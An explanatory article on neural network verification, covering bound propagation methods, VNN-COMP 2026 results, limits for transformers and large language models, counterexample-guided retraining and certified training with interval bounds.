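Suppose a neuron has 784 weights of size 0.05 and its input is 1 for the original image. If every pixel may change by 0.1, the neuron's input may change by up to 784 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 3.92, which is enough to make it unstable. If every pixel may change by only 0.02, the input changes by at most 0.784 and the neuron stays active. If only one pixel may change by 0.1, the input changes by at most 0.005. The same network may therefore have thousands of unstable neurons or almost none, depending on which changes to the image are allowed.

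The MetaRoom problems concern indoor object recognition by a robot's camera. Three tools settled 99 of the 100 problems, on convolutional networks with up to 7.4 million parameters. But the regions can be small. Ladner and colleagues give the example of a camera movement of 10⁻⁵ metres (0.01 mm), and a proof for that region doesn't cover a movement of a millimetre.

### Depth

The errors of interval arithmetic can grow very quickly with depth. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give the example of a layer that replaces two inputs, each between −1 and 1, with their sum and their difference. Adding these two results gives twice the first input, which is at most 2, but interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 4.

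Each copy of the same sum-and-difference layer doubles the interval limit, but the true limit doubles only every second layer. After 10 layers, the true limit is 32 and the interval limit is 1,024. After 20 layers, the true limit is 1,024 and the interval limit is about a million.

CROWN would give the exact bounds here because the example contains no ReLUs. In a ReLU network, it still loses some precision at each unstable neuron. The looser bounds can make more neurons in later layers appear unstable, which loosens the bounds further.

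### Attention layers

Transformers contain attention layers, which are harder to bound than ReLUs. An attention layer multiplies pairs of numbers to get scores, converts the scores into weights with a function called softmax, and uses the weights to average a third set of numbers. All of these numbers depend on the input.

Interval arithmetic can overestimate the range of even a single product because it treats the factors as independent. For example, if x is between −1 and 1, x² is between 0 and 1, but interval arithmetic gives x · x a range from −1 to 1.

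Softmax turns two scores s₁ and s₂ into the weights e^s₁/(e^s₁ + e^s₂) and e^s₂/(e^s₁ + e^s₂), which add up to 1. If both scores lie between −1 and 1, each weight lies between about 0.12 and 0.88. If the layer uses these weights to average two values that are both 1, the output is 1 whatever the scores are, but bounding the weights separately gives a range from 0.24 to 1.76. Better methods keep some of the connections between these values, but splitting an input range doesn't make any of the functions involved linear, as it does for a ReLU.

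The α,β-CROWN team, which contributed the vision transformers to the competition, had to simplify them considerably. One has two layers and the other three, with three attention heads (attention computations that run in parallel) per layer. The team also replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation. Layer normalisation divides values by a standard deviation computed from the current input, which adds another nonlinear step. Batch normalisation uses fixed constants after training, so it is linear.

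### How the competition compares tools

The organisers of VNN-COMP 2026 presented their results in Lisbon on 24 July. The regular track contained 3,373 problems in 24 sets, with 467 networks. A problem set enters this track if at least half of the participants vote for it. The other six sets went into an extended track.

All tools run on rented Amazon machines that cost the same. In 2026, ten of the 13 tools used a machine with 32 virtual processors and a graphics processor (GPU) with 24 GB of memory, and the other three used one with 64 virtual processors and no GPU. A correct answer earns the same points whether it comes after one second or just before the time limit. The organisers measure each tool's startup time and adjust the time limits accordingly.

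On each problem set, the tool with the most points scores 100 and the others score in proportion to their points. A set of 12 problems therefore counts as much as one of 1,080. The 2025 competition used essentially the same rules and hardware, with 16 sets in its regular track. Kaulen and colleagues ranked seven tools that year, after an eighth team withdrew during the evaluation.

| Tool | 2026 score (maximum 2,400) | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | 2025 score (maximum 1,600) |
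|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1,566.9 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | Did not enter |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 1,228.4 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 1,430.2 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 796.4 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 | 987.2 |
| SuperSimple (ninth) | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | Did not enter |

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. Vibecheck combines most of the methods in the previous two sections, including zonotopes, star sets, adjustable slopes and branch and bound on a GPU.

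SuperSimple is a deliberately basic entry that runs a PGD attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and stops if none of them settles the problem. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. For many of these problems, an ordinary attack can disprove a false property, but proving a true one takes branch and bound. The comparison is somewhat unfair to SuperSimple, because the teams that made several of the problem sets had removed the properties that CROWN proves easily.

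α,β-CROWN settled 94% of the regular problems. Almost a third of them come from safeNLP, a set of very small text classifiers, and without that set its share is 91%. Neither figure estimates how many real networks one could verify, since people propose problems that they expect at least some tools to solve within the competition's time limits.

### What α,β-CROWN settled in 2026

The table shows some of the largest networks, together with smaller ones that proved difficult. The time limits are averages per problem.

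| Problem set | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit | Proved | Disproved | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528, of which some or all vary | 20 min | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 10 min | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| Image generators (cGAN) | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 17 min | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 23 |
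| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 8 min | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | Under 30 s | 68 | 12 | 0 |

The VGG16 result doesn't establish that α,β-CROWN can prove VGG16 robust at the values of ε that researchers use for smaller classifiers, although it looks like the most impressive result. The properties range from allowing changes to a single pixel to allowing changes to the whole image. When only one pixel varies, each calculation still takes a lot of compute because the network has 138 million parameters, but nearly all of the input is fixed and few neurons are likely to be unstable. Ladner and colleagues do not break the 18 problems down by the number of varying pixels. At least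 one proof must allow changes everywhere in the image, but how hard that was depends on how large the changes could be.

The lattice networks have up to 67 million parameters, but most of their weights are zero and they have only two inputs. Five tools settled all 32 of their problems. The drone controller has only 275 parameters, the fewest in the table, yet neither PyRAT nor NNV proved any of its properties in the time available. These properties concern stability over rings of states around a target, rather than over a small neighbourhood of one input.

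The traffic sign classifiers are binarised, so their weights and the outputs of many neurons can only be −1 or 1. These outputs jump instead of changing smoothly, which makes it harder both to find attacks and to compute bounds. No tool proved any property of these networks, mainly because most of the properties are false. Of the 45 properties, 36 were disproved, so at most nine could be true.

The image classifier results also depend on how the α,β-CROWN team selected the problems. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the team removed images that plain CROWN could already prove, so the 80% that α,β-CROWN settled on CIFAR-100 is a share of the harder images. For the vision transformers, it removed images for which CROWN-like bounds easily proved the property or a PGD attack with 1,000 restarts found a counterexample. The property probably holds for most of the remaining 200 problems, so the 77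 open ones reflect the verifier's limits more than failures of the networks. These problems use ε = 1/255, the smallest change that an ordinary 8-bit image can represent.

Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, while no other tool reported more than 123. ACT also received ten penalties on other problem sets for wrong answers or missing counterexamples. Because the team had filtered out problems with easy-to-find counterexamples, an incorrect "holds" would be hard to notice here. The organisers gave ACT full points, which reduced α,β-CROWN's score for this set to 61.5.

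Even the number of parameters is sometimes uncertain. Zhou, Brix and colleagues tested BICCOS on what appear to be the same CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks and reported 14 to 32 million parameters. The higher figures would be more typical of the architecture, since Ladner and colleagues describe the larger CIFAR-100 network as almost identical to ResNet-18, a standard classifier with about 11 million parameters.

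Proving a few hundred properties also takes much less computing time than checking a whole test set. Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers, with 10,000 properties for each and a limit of 1,000 seconds per property. It timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 properties, and those timeouts alone add up to about 35 days on one machine. For one pair of networks, widening the layers raised timeouts from 658 to 1,433, though for another pair it made no difference.

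### Splitting the work across several GPUs

GPU memory sets a separate limit. Bound propagation has to store the network's weights and the coefficients that CROWN computes backward through the layers. A layer that connects 4,096 inputs to 262,144 neurons has about a billion weights, which take up 4 GB as 32-bit numbers. In a test by Vorobyov and Ilyushin with a batch of 2,048 inputs, CROWN needed 26.8 GB for a network with this one hidden layer, which would not fit on the GPU that most competition tools use.

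Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted two methods from the training of large AI models to auto_LiRPA, the library behind α,β-CROWN. One of them, tensor parallelism, gives each GPU part of every weight matrix and part of the coefficients. With two GPUs, each used 13.5 GB of memory, almost exactly half of what a single GPU needed.

Computing CROWN's limits for hidden neurons would require a lot of communication between the GPUs, so the implementation uses intervals for some of these limits instead. The resulting errors compound with depth. On a network with two layers of 256 neurons, the bounds matched those from a single GPU almost exactly. With four layers they were off by up to 5.6, and with six layers by up to 792. The bounds are still sound, but bounds this loose are unlikely to prove anything useful.

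Fully sharded data parallelism avoids this problem. Each GPU permanently stores only part of each weight matrix. Before processing a layer, the GPUs exchange parts so that each has the complete matrix, and afterwards they delete the parts they received. Sharding doesn't change the calculation each GPU performs, so the bounds are identical to the last bit. With two GPUs, this reduced peak memory on wide networks by 34 to 39%.

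The saving is below half because the coefficients are not split. Suppose a network has d layers of h neurons each, and CROWN keeps C coefficient matrices in memory at once. Vorobyov and Ilyushin estimate the peak number of stored values as

one GPU: (d + C)·h²

P GPUs: (d/P + 1 + C)·h²

With d = 4 and C = 4, two GPUs reduce this from 8h² to 7h² per GPU (12.5%), and no number of GPUs can reduce it below 5h². The measured savings were larger than the formula predicts, which Vorobyov and Ilyushin attribute to overheads the formula omits.

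Vorobyov and Ilyushin also combined the method with branch and bound to complete a proof for the larger CIFAR-100 classifier. But single-GPU verifiers can already handle that network, whose weights need at most about 130 MB by the highest published parameter count. The proof therefore confirms that the method works, but doesn't show that it can verify networks that were previously too large.

During branch and bound, the adjustable slopes α, rather than the weights, took up most of the memory. If each of 10,000 neurons in one layer has its own slope for each of 10,000 neurons in an earlier layer, there are 100 million slopes, which take up 400 MB. Vorobyov and Ilyushin regard splitting these slopes across GPUs as the main task for future work.

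More GPUs can also process more cases at once, but this helps only a little against exponential growth. If every split leaves both cases unresolved, doubling the number of GPUs allows one more level of splitting in the same time, and a thousand times as many GPUs allow about ten more.

### Large language models

None of the networks that Ladner and colleagues describe is a large language model. The closest are the safeNLP classifiers, which recognise, for example, when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. A language model called Sentence-BERT converts each sentence into numbers, which a small network with 128 hidden ReLUs classifies. To create the properties, Marco Casadio and colleagues altered each sentence without changing its meaning, partly with another language model, and took the smallest box containing the resulting points.

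The verifier proves that the small network gives the right label to every point in the box. It doesn't analyse Sentence-BERT, which might map a new paraphrase to a point outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply. The proof also doesn't cover what a chatbot says in reply. Casadio and colleagues suggest using verified classifiers as filters that screen messages before they reach a larger model.

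Proving something about the larger model itself would be much harder. A language model with 7 billion parameters, small by current standards, is about 90,000 times the size of the competition's vision transformers. Storing its weights as 32-bit numbers would take 28 GB, and the verifier would need more memory to compute bounds. The model would also have many more attention layers, each of which loosens the bounds.

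Language models also produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the next input. A property of a 200-token reply therefore involves 200 runs of the network, with many possible continuations at each step. Developers would first need to write the property as a formula. This is easy when the property is that one score must exceed another, but there is no agreed formula for "this reply contains no harmful advice".

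In the title of their 2026 preprint *ZonoGPT*, Hai Duong, Thanh Le and ThanhVu Nguyen, who also work on NeuralSAT, describe it as a step towards verifying large GPT models.

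## How often do trained networks fail verification, and what is done then?

When a network is small enough for a verifier to determine whether it satisfies a property, the verifier often finds a violation. The 2025 competition provides broad evidence of this. Kaulen and colleagues describe how developers trained many of the networks and what the verifiers found. The table gives α,β-CROWN's verdicts on six of the problem sets.

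| Problem set | Training | Property | Proved | Violated | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft advisories) | On data alone | Ten safety rules over fixed ranges of sensor readings | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Collins (remaining life of aircraft parts) | On sensor data | Robustness, monotonicity, expected output ranges | 39 | 23 | 0 |
| safeNLP (text classifiers) | With PGD, on regions of the kind later verified | Same label throughout a region around a sentence | 433 | 647 | 0 |
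| CORA (image classifiers) | Three methods, including ordinary training | Local robustness | 22 | 131 | 27 |
| cersyve (safety certificates) | Pre-training, in some cases with fine-tuning | Two safety conditions over the whole state space | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| LSNC-ReLU (drone controller) | CT-BaB, a form of certified training | Stability in rings around a target | 68 | 12 | 0 |

### Networks trained on data alone

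About a quarter of the 186 ACAS Xu checks (47) end in a violation. The first four properties apply to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each. The published results identify each check only by a number. If the numbers follow the order of the properties, at least 38 of the violations concern φ2, the property about a distant and much slower intruder. Katz and colleagues checked φ2 on 36 networks, and at least 33 of those violate it under the same assumption.

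These failures are fairly mild, because a network that breaks φ2 ranks clear-of-conflict as the worst of the five advisories somewhere in the region and so would advise a needless turn there. Property 3 matters more. Cordeiro and colleagues describe it as requiring that the network not advise clear-of-conflict when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. By the same numbering, three networks appear to break both property 3 and property 4.

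Even these violations may not all be faults, because some may come from applying a property to a network it was not meant for. Katz and colleagues left nine networks out of their check of φ2, whereas the competition applies the first four properties to every network.

The Collins networks estimate how long a mechanical part will last, and they fail 23 of their 62 properties. Some of these properties are demanding, because the robustness ones let 2 to 16 inputs change by 5% to 40%, and a large change in a sensor reading might justify a different estimate.

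### Networks trained against the property

For safeNLP, Casadio and his team trained with a PGD attack inside a box around each sentence, the same kind of box that the verifier later checked. The verifier, α,β-CROWN, still found a counterexample in 647 of the 1,080 boxes it checked, or 60%.

An ordinary test could easily have missed most of them. SobolBox, which relies on sampling, found counterexamples in only 215 boxes.

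Some of these properties may be impossible to satisfy. If the box around one sentence also contains a sentence with the opposite label, no network can give the whole box one label and still classify both sentences correctly. A violation doesn't show that the classifier mislabels any real sentence. Each box has 30 dimensions, and so about a billion corners, but it contains the embeddings of only a limited number of sentences. Flinkow and colleagues point out that the region around a sentence's embedding may contain no other valid sentence.

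The CORA problems allow a comparison of training methods because every network has the same seven layers of 250 neurons. The CORA team trained these networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, using ordinary training, training on interval bounds and set-based training for each data set. According to *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification*, set-based training computes an enclosure of all outputs that a set of inputs can produce. It gives each possible output its own gradient, so training can shrink the enclosure directly.

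The published results don't name the training method behind each verdict. However, the first 60 problems appear to cycle through three networks with very different results:

- For one network, α,β-CROWN proved 19 of 20 properties and disproved the other.
- For another, it disproved at least 18 of 20.
- For the remaining one, it disproved two and left 18 open.

The most likely explanation is that these are the three training methods applied to one data set, and that one of the two robust methods produced the 19 proofs. If so, the choice of method can determine whether nearly all properties can be proved or none can. The advantage apparently didn't extend to the other data sets, since the remaining 120 problems yielded only three proofs.

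### Why these shares are not failure rates

In the regular track of 2025, α,β-CROWN proved 1,493 properties and disproved 1,082. The people who propose the problems largely determine this ratio, so it doesn't show that trained networks break about 42% of their properties.

Some verification problems are unrelated to training. SoundnessBench consists of 50 properties that its designers made false to catch verifiers that wrongly report "holds". Half of the SAT ReLU problems are also false by design. The two-level lattice networks and the limits on their outputs are randomly generated.

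Other teams remove properties that are too easy to disprove. One set has 69 properties for networks that predict settings for an electricity grid. Its designers chose the size of the input changes and the permitted error so that a simple PGD attack found no counterexample, but α,β-CROWN still disproved 5 of the properties.

safeNLP comes closest to a real failure rate, because its team drew the 1,080 boxes at random from a larger collection. The 60% is therefore a reasonable estimate for these two classifiers and this way of building boxes. It says little about other text classifiers.

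### From a counterexample to a new network

A counterexample gives the developer a specific input to work on. The usual response is counterexample-guided retraining:

1. Run the verifier on every property and collect the counterexamples.
2. Decide which of them could matter in use.
3. Add those to the training data, or to the points where training evaluates the penalty.
4. Retrain from the current weights, with the original data still in the loss.
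5. Freeze the new weights and verify every property again.

The second step can make retraining unnecessary. Cordeiro and colleagues argue that there is no reason to require particular behaviour on inputs a network never receives in normal operation. If the counterexample is such an input, the developer should probably correct the region P instead of the network. Deciding whether it is takes judgement, since the inputs a network will receive usually have no precise mathematical description.

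In the third step, the developer can use a counterexample as an ordinary training example only if the correct output is known. For local robustness, it is known, because every image within ε of a given "7" should also get the label 7. Property 3 of ACAS Xu doesn't determine the correct output, because it rules out only clear-of-conflict and permits the other four advisories. Labelling the counterexample "strong left" would require more than the property does, and strong left might be bad advice. A penalty from a differentiable logic doesn't require the developer to choose one advisory, because it is zero as soon as any permitted advisory scores better than clear-of-conflict.

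Adversarial training is a similar loop that uses an attack instead of the verifier. An attack is fast enough to run at every training step, but training has a clear stopping point only when a verifier proves that the property holds. Many developers would therefore use attacks for most of the training and run the verifier only occasionally.

### Why the loop may not end

Suppose the developer of the small network wants to repair the violation of "f ≤ 0.4" and lets training adjust only the point t at which the second unit switches on:

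f(x) = relu(x) − 2·relu(x − t)

At the start, t = 0.5. For any t between 0 and 1, the output rises to a peak of t at x = t and then falls. The verifier returns the peak, x = 0.5, as a counterexample, and retraining moves t until the penalty at x = 0.5 is zero. This happens at t = 0.45, where f(0.5) = 0.4. But the peak has now moved to x = 0.45, where the output is 0.45. The verifier returns that point, and the loop continues:

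| Retraining rounds | t | Highest output | Output at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 | −0.1 |
| 2 | 0.425 | 0.425 | −0.15 |
| 3 | 0.4125 | 0.4125 | −0.175 |

Each round halves the excess over 0.4, so the excess never reaches zero. The loss is zero at every counterexample found so far, but the network still violates the property.

Training for a slightly stricter limit solves the problem here. If the penalty uses the limit f ≤ 0.39 while the verifier still checks f ≤ 0.4, t falls to about 0.397 after four rounds, and the property holds.

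The last column shows that repairing one property has broken another. The original network satisfies "f ≥ −0.05" everywhere because its output never falls below 0, but after one round of retraining, its output at x = 1 is −0.1. If a training example requires an output of 0 at x = 1, the repair has also made the network less accurate.

A better network has t = 0.4 and a weight of 5/3 instead of 2. Its output peaks at 0.4 and returns to 0 at x = 1, so it satisfies both properties and the training example. The loop can't find this network because it adjusts only t. Real training adjusts all the weights, but it can still miss a solution, and sometimes no solution exists because the data and the property conflict. Having hundreds of inputs also leaves far more room for new counterexamples.

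Each round of retraining also voids the earlier proofs, and the amount of rechecking depends on how many properties share a network. Most ACAS Xu networks have only four properties in the competition, so rechecking a network takes less than eight minutes even if every query uses its full 116 seconds. The 1,080 safeNLP properties share two networks, and each property has a limit of 20 seconds. Retraining both classifiers to fix a single box would void all 433 proofs, and repeating every check could take up to six hours.

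### Retraining safety certificates

The cersyve problems come from a project that uses this kind of loop. A safety certificate is a function that labels some states of a controlled system as safe. Every state it labels safe must satisfy the system's constraint, such as keeping a minimum distance from an obstacle, and the controller must lead from each of these states to another state labelled safe. If both conditions hold, a system that starts in a state labelled safe never breaks the constraint.

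These conditions apply to every state in a bounded space, not only to small regions around data points. Yujie Yang and colleagues combine the certificate, the controller and a model of the system's dynamics into one network, so that an ordinary verifier can check them together. Their toolkit offers pre-training, adversarial training and training guided by a verifier. The networks have about 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs.

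Yang and colleagues supply a pre-trained and a fine-tuned certificate for each of nine control tasks. The competition used 12 problems, of which six ended in violations and six in proofs. This even split would be expected if every pre-trained certificate failed and every fine-tuned one passed, but the published verdicts don't identify the certificates, so this explanation is unconfirmed. The first eight verdicts are two violations, two proofs, two violations and two proofs, which would fit the explanation if each certificate accounts for two neighbouring problems.

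Verification was fast enough to repeat often. α,β-CROWN needed 7 to 9 seconds for at least four of the six proofs, including about 6 seconds of start-up time. Other tools were less successful at the proofs. PyRAT, for example, found all six violations but proved only two properties.

A certificate can pass verification without being useful. One that labels no state as safe meets both conditions, because there are no states for which they could fail. Retraining can therefore remove counterexamples by shrinking the set of states labelled safe, so developers need to measure the size of this set separately.

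### Training on regions instead of points

CT-BaB, short for certified training with branch and bound, divides the input region into boxes and computes a bound on the worst violation in each. Training then lowers these bounds. Where a bound remains too high, CT-BaB splits the box into smaller ones, much as a verifier would. This approach is meant to avoid correcting the network one counterexample at a time, since each bound covers every point in its box.

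The α,β-CROWN team used this method for the drone controller in the LSNC-ReLU problems, aiming to show that the controller brings the drone back to a target state. The proof uses a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. If every step of the controlled system lowers V, the drone approaches the target. CT-BaB trained V and the controller together, and a small ReLU network modeled the drone's physics.

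Each of the 80 problems concerns a ring of states in which V lies between two randomly chosen values. α,β-CROWN proved the property for 68 rings and disproved it for 12. If rings overlap, one state can violate the property in several of them, so a few states could account for all 12 violations. The controller therefore doesn't necessarily fail in 15% of its states. The 68 proofs establish stability for the whole region only if the proved rings together cover it.

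Violations like these don't always require retraining. If the lowest value of V at which the property fails is 2.3, for example, the developer could try to prove stability only for states with V below 2. The weights don't change, so the proofs for all rings below that value still hold, but the guarantee covers fewer starting positions.

### Building the property into the network

Developers can also add an output layer that makes a violation impossible. For "f ≤ 0.4", one extra ReLU is enough:

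g(x) = f(x) − relu(f(x) − 0.4)

If f(x) is at most 0.4, the extra unit outputs 0 and g(x) equals f(x). Otherwise the unit subtracts the excess over 0.4, so g(x) is 0.4. This works for any weights in f, so no repair loop is needed, and retraining can't break the property as long as the last layer stays in place.

A verifier may still fail to prove a property that holds by construction. Interval arithmetic gives g an upper bound of 1, because it ignores that both terms contain the same f. CROWN with the lower line α(f − 0.4) gives

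g ≤ (1 − α)·f + 0.4·α

DeepPoly's area rule sets α = 0, which gives a bound no better than the bound on f itself. Setting α = 1 gives a bound of exactly 0.4, and α-CROWN can find this slope by optimisation.

The same idea works for a linear condition on several outputs. If y is the list of outputs and the condition is a·y ≤ b, the layer returns

y − a·relu(a·y − b)/(a·a)

which is the closest point that satisfies the condition. With several conditions at once, finding the closest point generally requires solving a small optimisation problem every time the network runs. The conditions must also be compatible with each other, since no layer can satisfy "f ≤ 0.4" and "f ≥ 0.5" together.

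Such a layer guarantees that the outputs meet the condition, but it doesn't make them correct. Wherever f exceeds 0.4, g is constant, so the ordinary loss provides no gradient there and training through the layer can't improve the prediction.

In the extreme case of property φ2, an added layer could make every network satisfy the property. The layer would check whether the intruder is distant and slow and, if clear-of-conflict has the highest score, lower that score to just below the next highest. But ACAS Xu chooses the advisory with the lowest score, so the aircraft would receive the same advisory as before unless the other four scores were all nearly equal. This repair would replace at least 38 violations with proofs but would not prevent the needless turns.

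Some properties can't be enforced by an output layer. To enforce local robustness, the layer would need the correct label of every image near the one it receives, and having those labels would make the rest of the network unnecessary. Monotonicity, which some of the Collins properties require, relates the outputs for two inputs, but the layer processes only one input at a time. Developers can guarantee monotonicity by allowing only non-negative weights between the layers. With ReLUs, however, this also forces the output to be convex, so the network can't represent a curve that rises steeply and then levels off.

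Stability permits a partial solution. For a target state x\* and any network h, the function

V(x) = |h(x) − h(x\*)| + 0.01·|x − x\*|

is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, whatever the weights of h are. The other condition, that V falls at every step, also depends on the controller and on how the drone moves, so it still needs a verifier.

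## Does certified training make separate verification unnecessary?

When no output layer can enforce a property, developers can still try to obtain a proof through training. Adversarial training can't provide one because an attack may miss the worst case. Certified training instead lowers a computed upper bound on the worst case. If that bound falls far enough, the property holds for the whole input region, and separate verification seems unnecessary.

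### A loss that can serve as a proof

The best-known method is training with interval bound propagation (IBP), which Sven Gowal and colleagues published in 2018. It runs interval arithmetic through the network at every training step. For an image with ten possible labels, the intervals give a lower limit m on the correct label's lead over each of the nine wrong labels, valid for every image within ε. The loss is cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, with these worst-case leads in place of the actual ones:

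interval loss = log(1 + e^(−m₁) + … + e^(−m₉))

The bound certifies the image exactly when all nine limits are positive (De Palma, 2026, *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*). The correct label then has the highest score throughout the region.

The loss alone is often enough to tell whether an image is certified. If it is below log 2 (about 0.693), the nine exponentials add up to less than 1, so each is below 1, every limit is positive, and the image is certified. If the loss is log 10 (about 2.303) or more, the exponentials add up to at least 9, so at least one limit is zero or negative and the image is not certified. Between these values, either is possible. For example, nine limits of 0.1 give a loss of 2.21 and certify the image, while one limit of −0.1 and eight limits of 10 give a loss of 0.74 and do not certify it.

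Even the average loss limits how many images can go uncertified. No image can have a negative loss, so if the average is 0.01, at most 0.01/0.693, or 1.4%, of the images can have a loss of 0.693 or more. The bound therefore certifies at least 98.6% of the images.

The case for skipping separate verification is strongest when a property covers one fixed region, such as "f ≤ 0.6" for −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 or the ACAS Xu rules. The region is the same in training and in use, so an interval penalty of zero at the final weights proves the property. The interval calculation is itself an incomplete verifier, so a developer who gets this result has verified the network without a second tool. Training rarely brings the penalty to zero for image classifiers.

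### What a low bound leaves open

Training computes the bound just before it changes the weights, so even the bound for the last batch of images applies to a slightly different network from the final one. In *CTBENCH*, a comparison of certified training methods under the same conditions, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) also average the weights from different stages of training for some methods, which produces a network for which training never computed a bound. Their networks also contain batch normalisation, which uses statistics of the current batch during training but fixed constants afterwards. The remedy is to freeze the weights and these constants and recompute the interval bounds, which takes little more time than running the network.

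A developer who expects to update the network later can compute a bound that holds for a range of weights instead. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) treats the weights as intervals too, which gives an upper limit on the loss for every network in the range. For the small network f(x) = relu(x) − 2·relu(x − 0.5), the interval bound is 1.1 if the first ReLU's output weight can be anything from 0.9 to 1.1. "f ≤ 1.1" therefore still holds after any update within that range.

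New images are a larger problem, because the bound for a training image covers only images within ε of it, and a test image almost always lies outside all of these regions. Developers therefore have to compute a new bound for each test image. Interval bounds are fast enough to compute even for every image the network receives in use, but nobody knows the correct label of such an image. The bound can show only that the network gives the same label to every image within ε, and that label may be wrong.

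A proof for one ε also covers every smaller ε, but no larger one. If a single-layer classifier gives the correct label a lead of 1 on an image, and the absolute values of the relevant weights add up to 50, the worst-case lead is 1 − 50ε. For ε = 2/255 this is 0.61, so the image is certified. For ε = 8/255 it is −0.57, and because interval bounds are exact for a single layer, a counterexample exists as long as no pixel value is too close to the ends of its range.

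Finally, many images never reach the threshold. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255, Mao and colleagues could prove robustness for only 55.99% of test images after IBP training. They adjusted the regularisation until performance on training and validation data roughly matched, so the share for training images is probably similar. For the remaining images, the interval loss doesn't show whether the network is robust, and a stronger verifier may still find a proof.

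### Why loose bounds cost accuracy

The small network satisfies "f ≤ 0.6", but its interval upper bound is 1. The interval penalty is therefore 0.4, so training changes the network even though it already satisfies the property.

Suppose training can adjust the two output weights a and b:

f(x) = a·relu(x) − b·relu(x − 0.5)

Initially, a = 1 and b = 2. The interval upper bound is a, so gradient descent on the penalty lowers a to 0.6 and leaves b unchanged. The output at x = 0.5 falls from 0.5 to 0.3, and the output at x = 1 falls from 0 to −0.4. If the original outputs match the training data, the ordinary loss can correct the error at x = 1 by lowering b to 1.2, but it can't correct the error at x = 0.5 without raising the interval penalty again. The network's final maximum output is 0.3, half of what the property allows.

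A different network computes the original function on this region and has no such problem:

g(x) = relu(0.5 − relu(x − 0.5) − relu(0.5 − x))

The outputs of the two inner ReLUs cannot be negative, so g is at most 0.5, and the outer ReLU keeps it at 0 or above. Interval arithmetic now gives the exact range, from 0 to 0.5. IBP training works well when it finds weights like these, for which the fast interval bound is accurate. However, searching for such weights restricts the network and often makes it worse at its original task.

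The loss of accuracy depends on the data and on ε. On MNIST with ε = 0.1, Mao and colleagues' IBP network classifies 98.87% of unmodified test images correctly, compared with 99.50% after ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, accuracy is 91.27% after ordinary training, but 67.49% after IBP training for ε = 2/255 and 48.51% for ε = 8/255.

Mao and colleagues also measured the accuracy of the intervals as the ratio of the width of the best possible bounds to the width of the interval bounds on a locally linear version of the network. A ratio of 1 means the interval bounds are the best possible. For small ε, the networks with the most proved images had the lowest ratios, close to 0. Forcing the intervals to be accurate had evidently hurt the other networks more than it helped them. For large ε, the pattern was less clear, and all the networks had much higher ratios.

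### The paradox of certified training

In experiments, training on tighter relaxations has often produced worse networks than training on intervals. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues called this the paradox of certified training in 2022. It is a paradox because tighter bounds reduce unnecessary penalties, which should produce better networks. On the small network, for example, α-CROWN's bound of 0.75 would reduce the penalty for "f ≤ 0.6" from 0.4 to 0.15.

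Their explanation, as Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) summarise it in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, is that tighter relaxations make the loss discontinuous and harder to optimise. DeepPoly's rule for choosing the lower line of a ReLU shows how a jump can happen. Let training move the point t at which the small network's second ReLU switches on:

f(x) = relu(x) − 2·relu(x − t)

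For t = 0.01, the rule gives a slope of 0 and an upper bound on f of 1. For t = −0.01, it gives a slope of 1 and a bound of 1.98. The network hardly changes between the two, and its true maximum moves only from 0.01 to 0. The gradient at t = 0.01 does not reflect the jump in the bound. The interval bound is 1 in both cases.

A second explanation is that training may change how accurate the bounds are. Melis and colleagues cite earlier work by Mao and others, which found that IBP training makes IBP's own bounds more accurate, while training on other relaxations does not have this effect on theirs, so a bound that starts out tighter may end up less useful.

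Smoothing the loss should make tight relaxations the better choice if discontinuity is the whole explanation. Stefan Balauca and colleagues tried Gaussian smoothing, which averages the loss over small random changes. Mao and colleagues, including Balauca, still describe intervals as the most effective relaxation for training, so smoothing has not removed the paradox.

The paradox that tighter bounds train worse networks doesn't always hold. CROWN-IBP uses intervals for the hidden layers and the tighter CROWN bounds for the output. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) tuned IBP and CROWN-IBP with the same automated search. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255, CROWN-IBP classified 76.33% of unmodified images correctly and was proved robust on 60.94%, compared with 69.18% and 55.99% for one of the best IBP networks. With ε = 8/255, CROWN-IBP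 no longer had an advantage in proofs, and it worked best when training ended on almost pure intervals. Earlier comparisons probably made tighter bounds look worse than they are, at least for small ε.

### Mixing the attack and the bound

The most successful methods combine the interval bound, which is too high, with an attack, which is too low.

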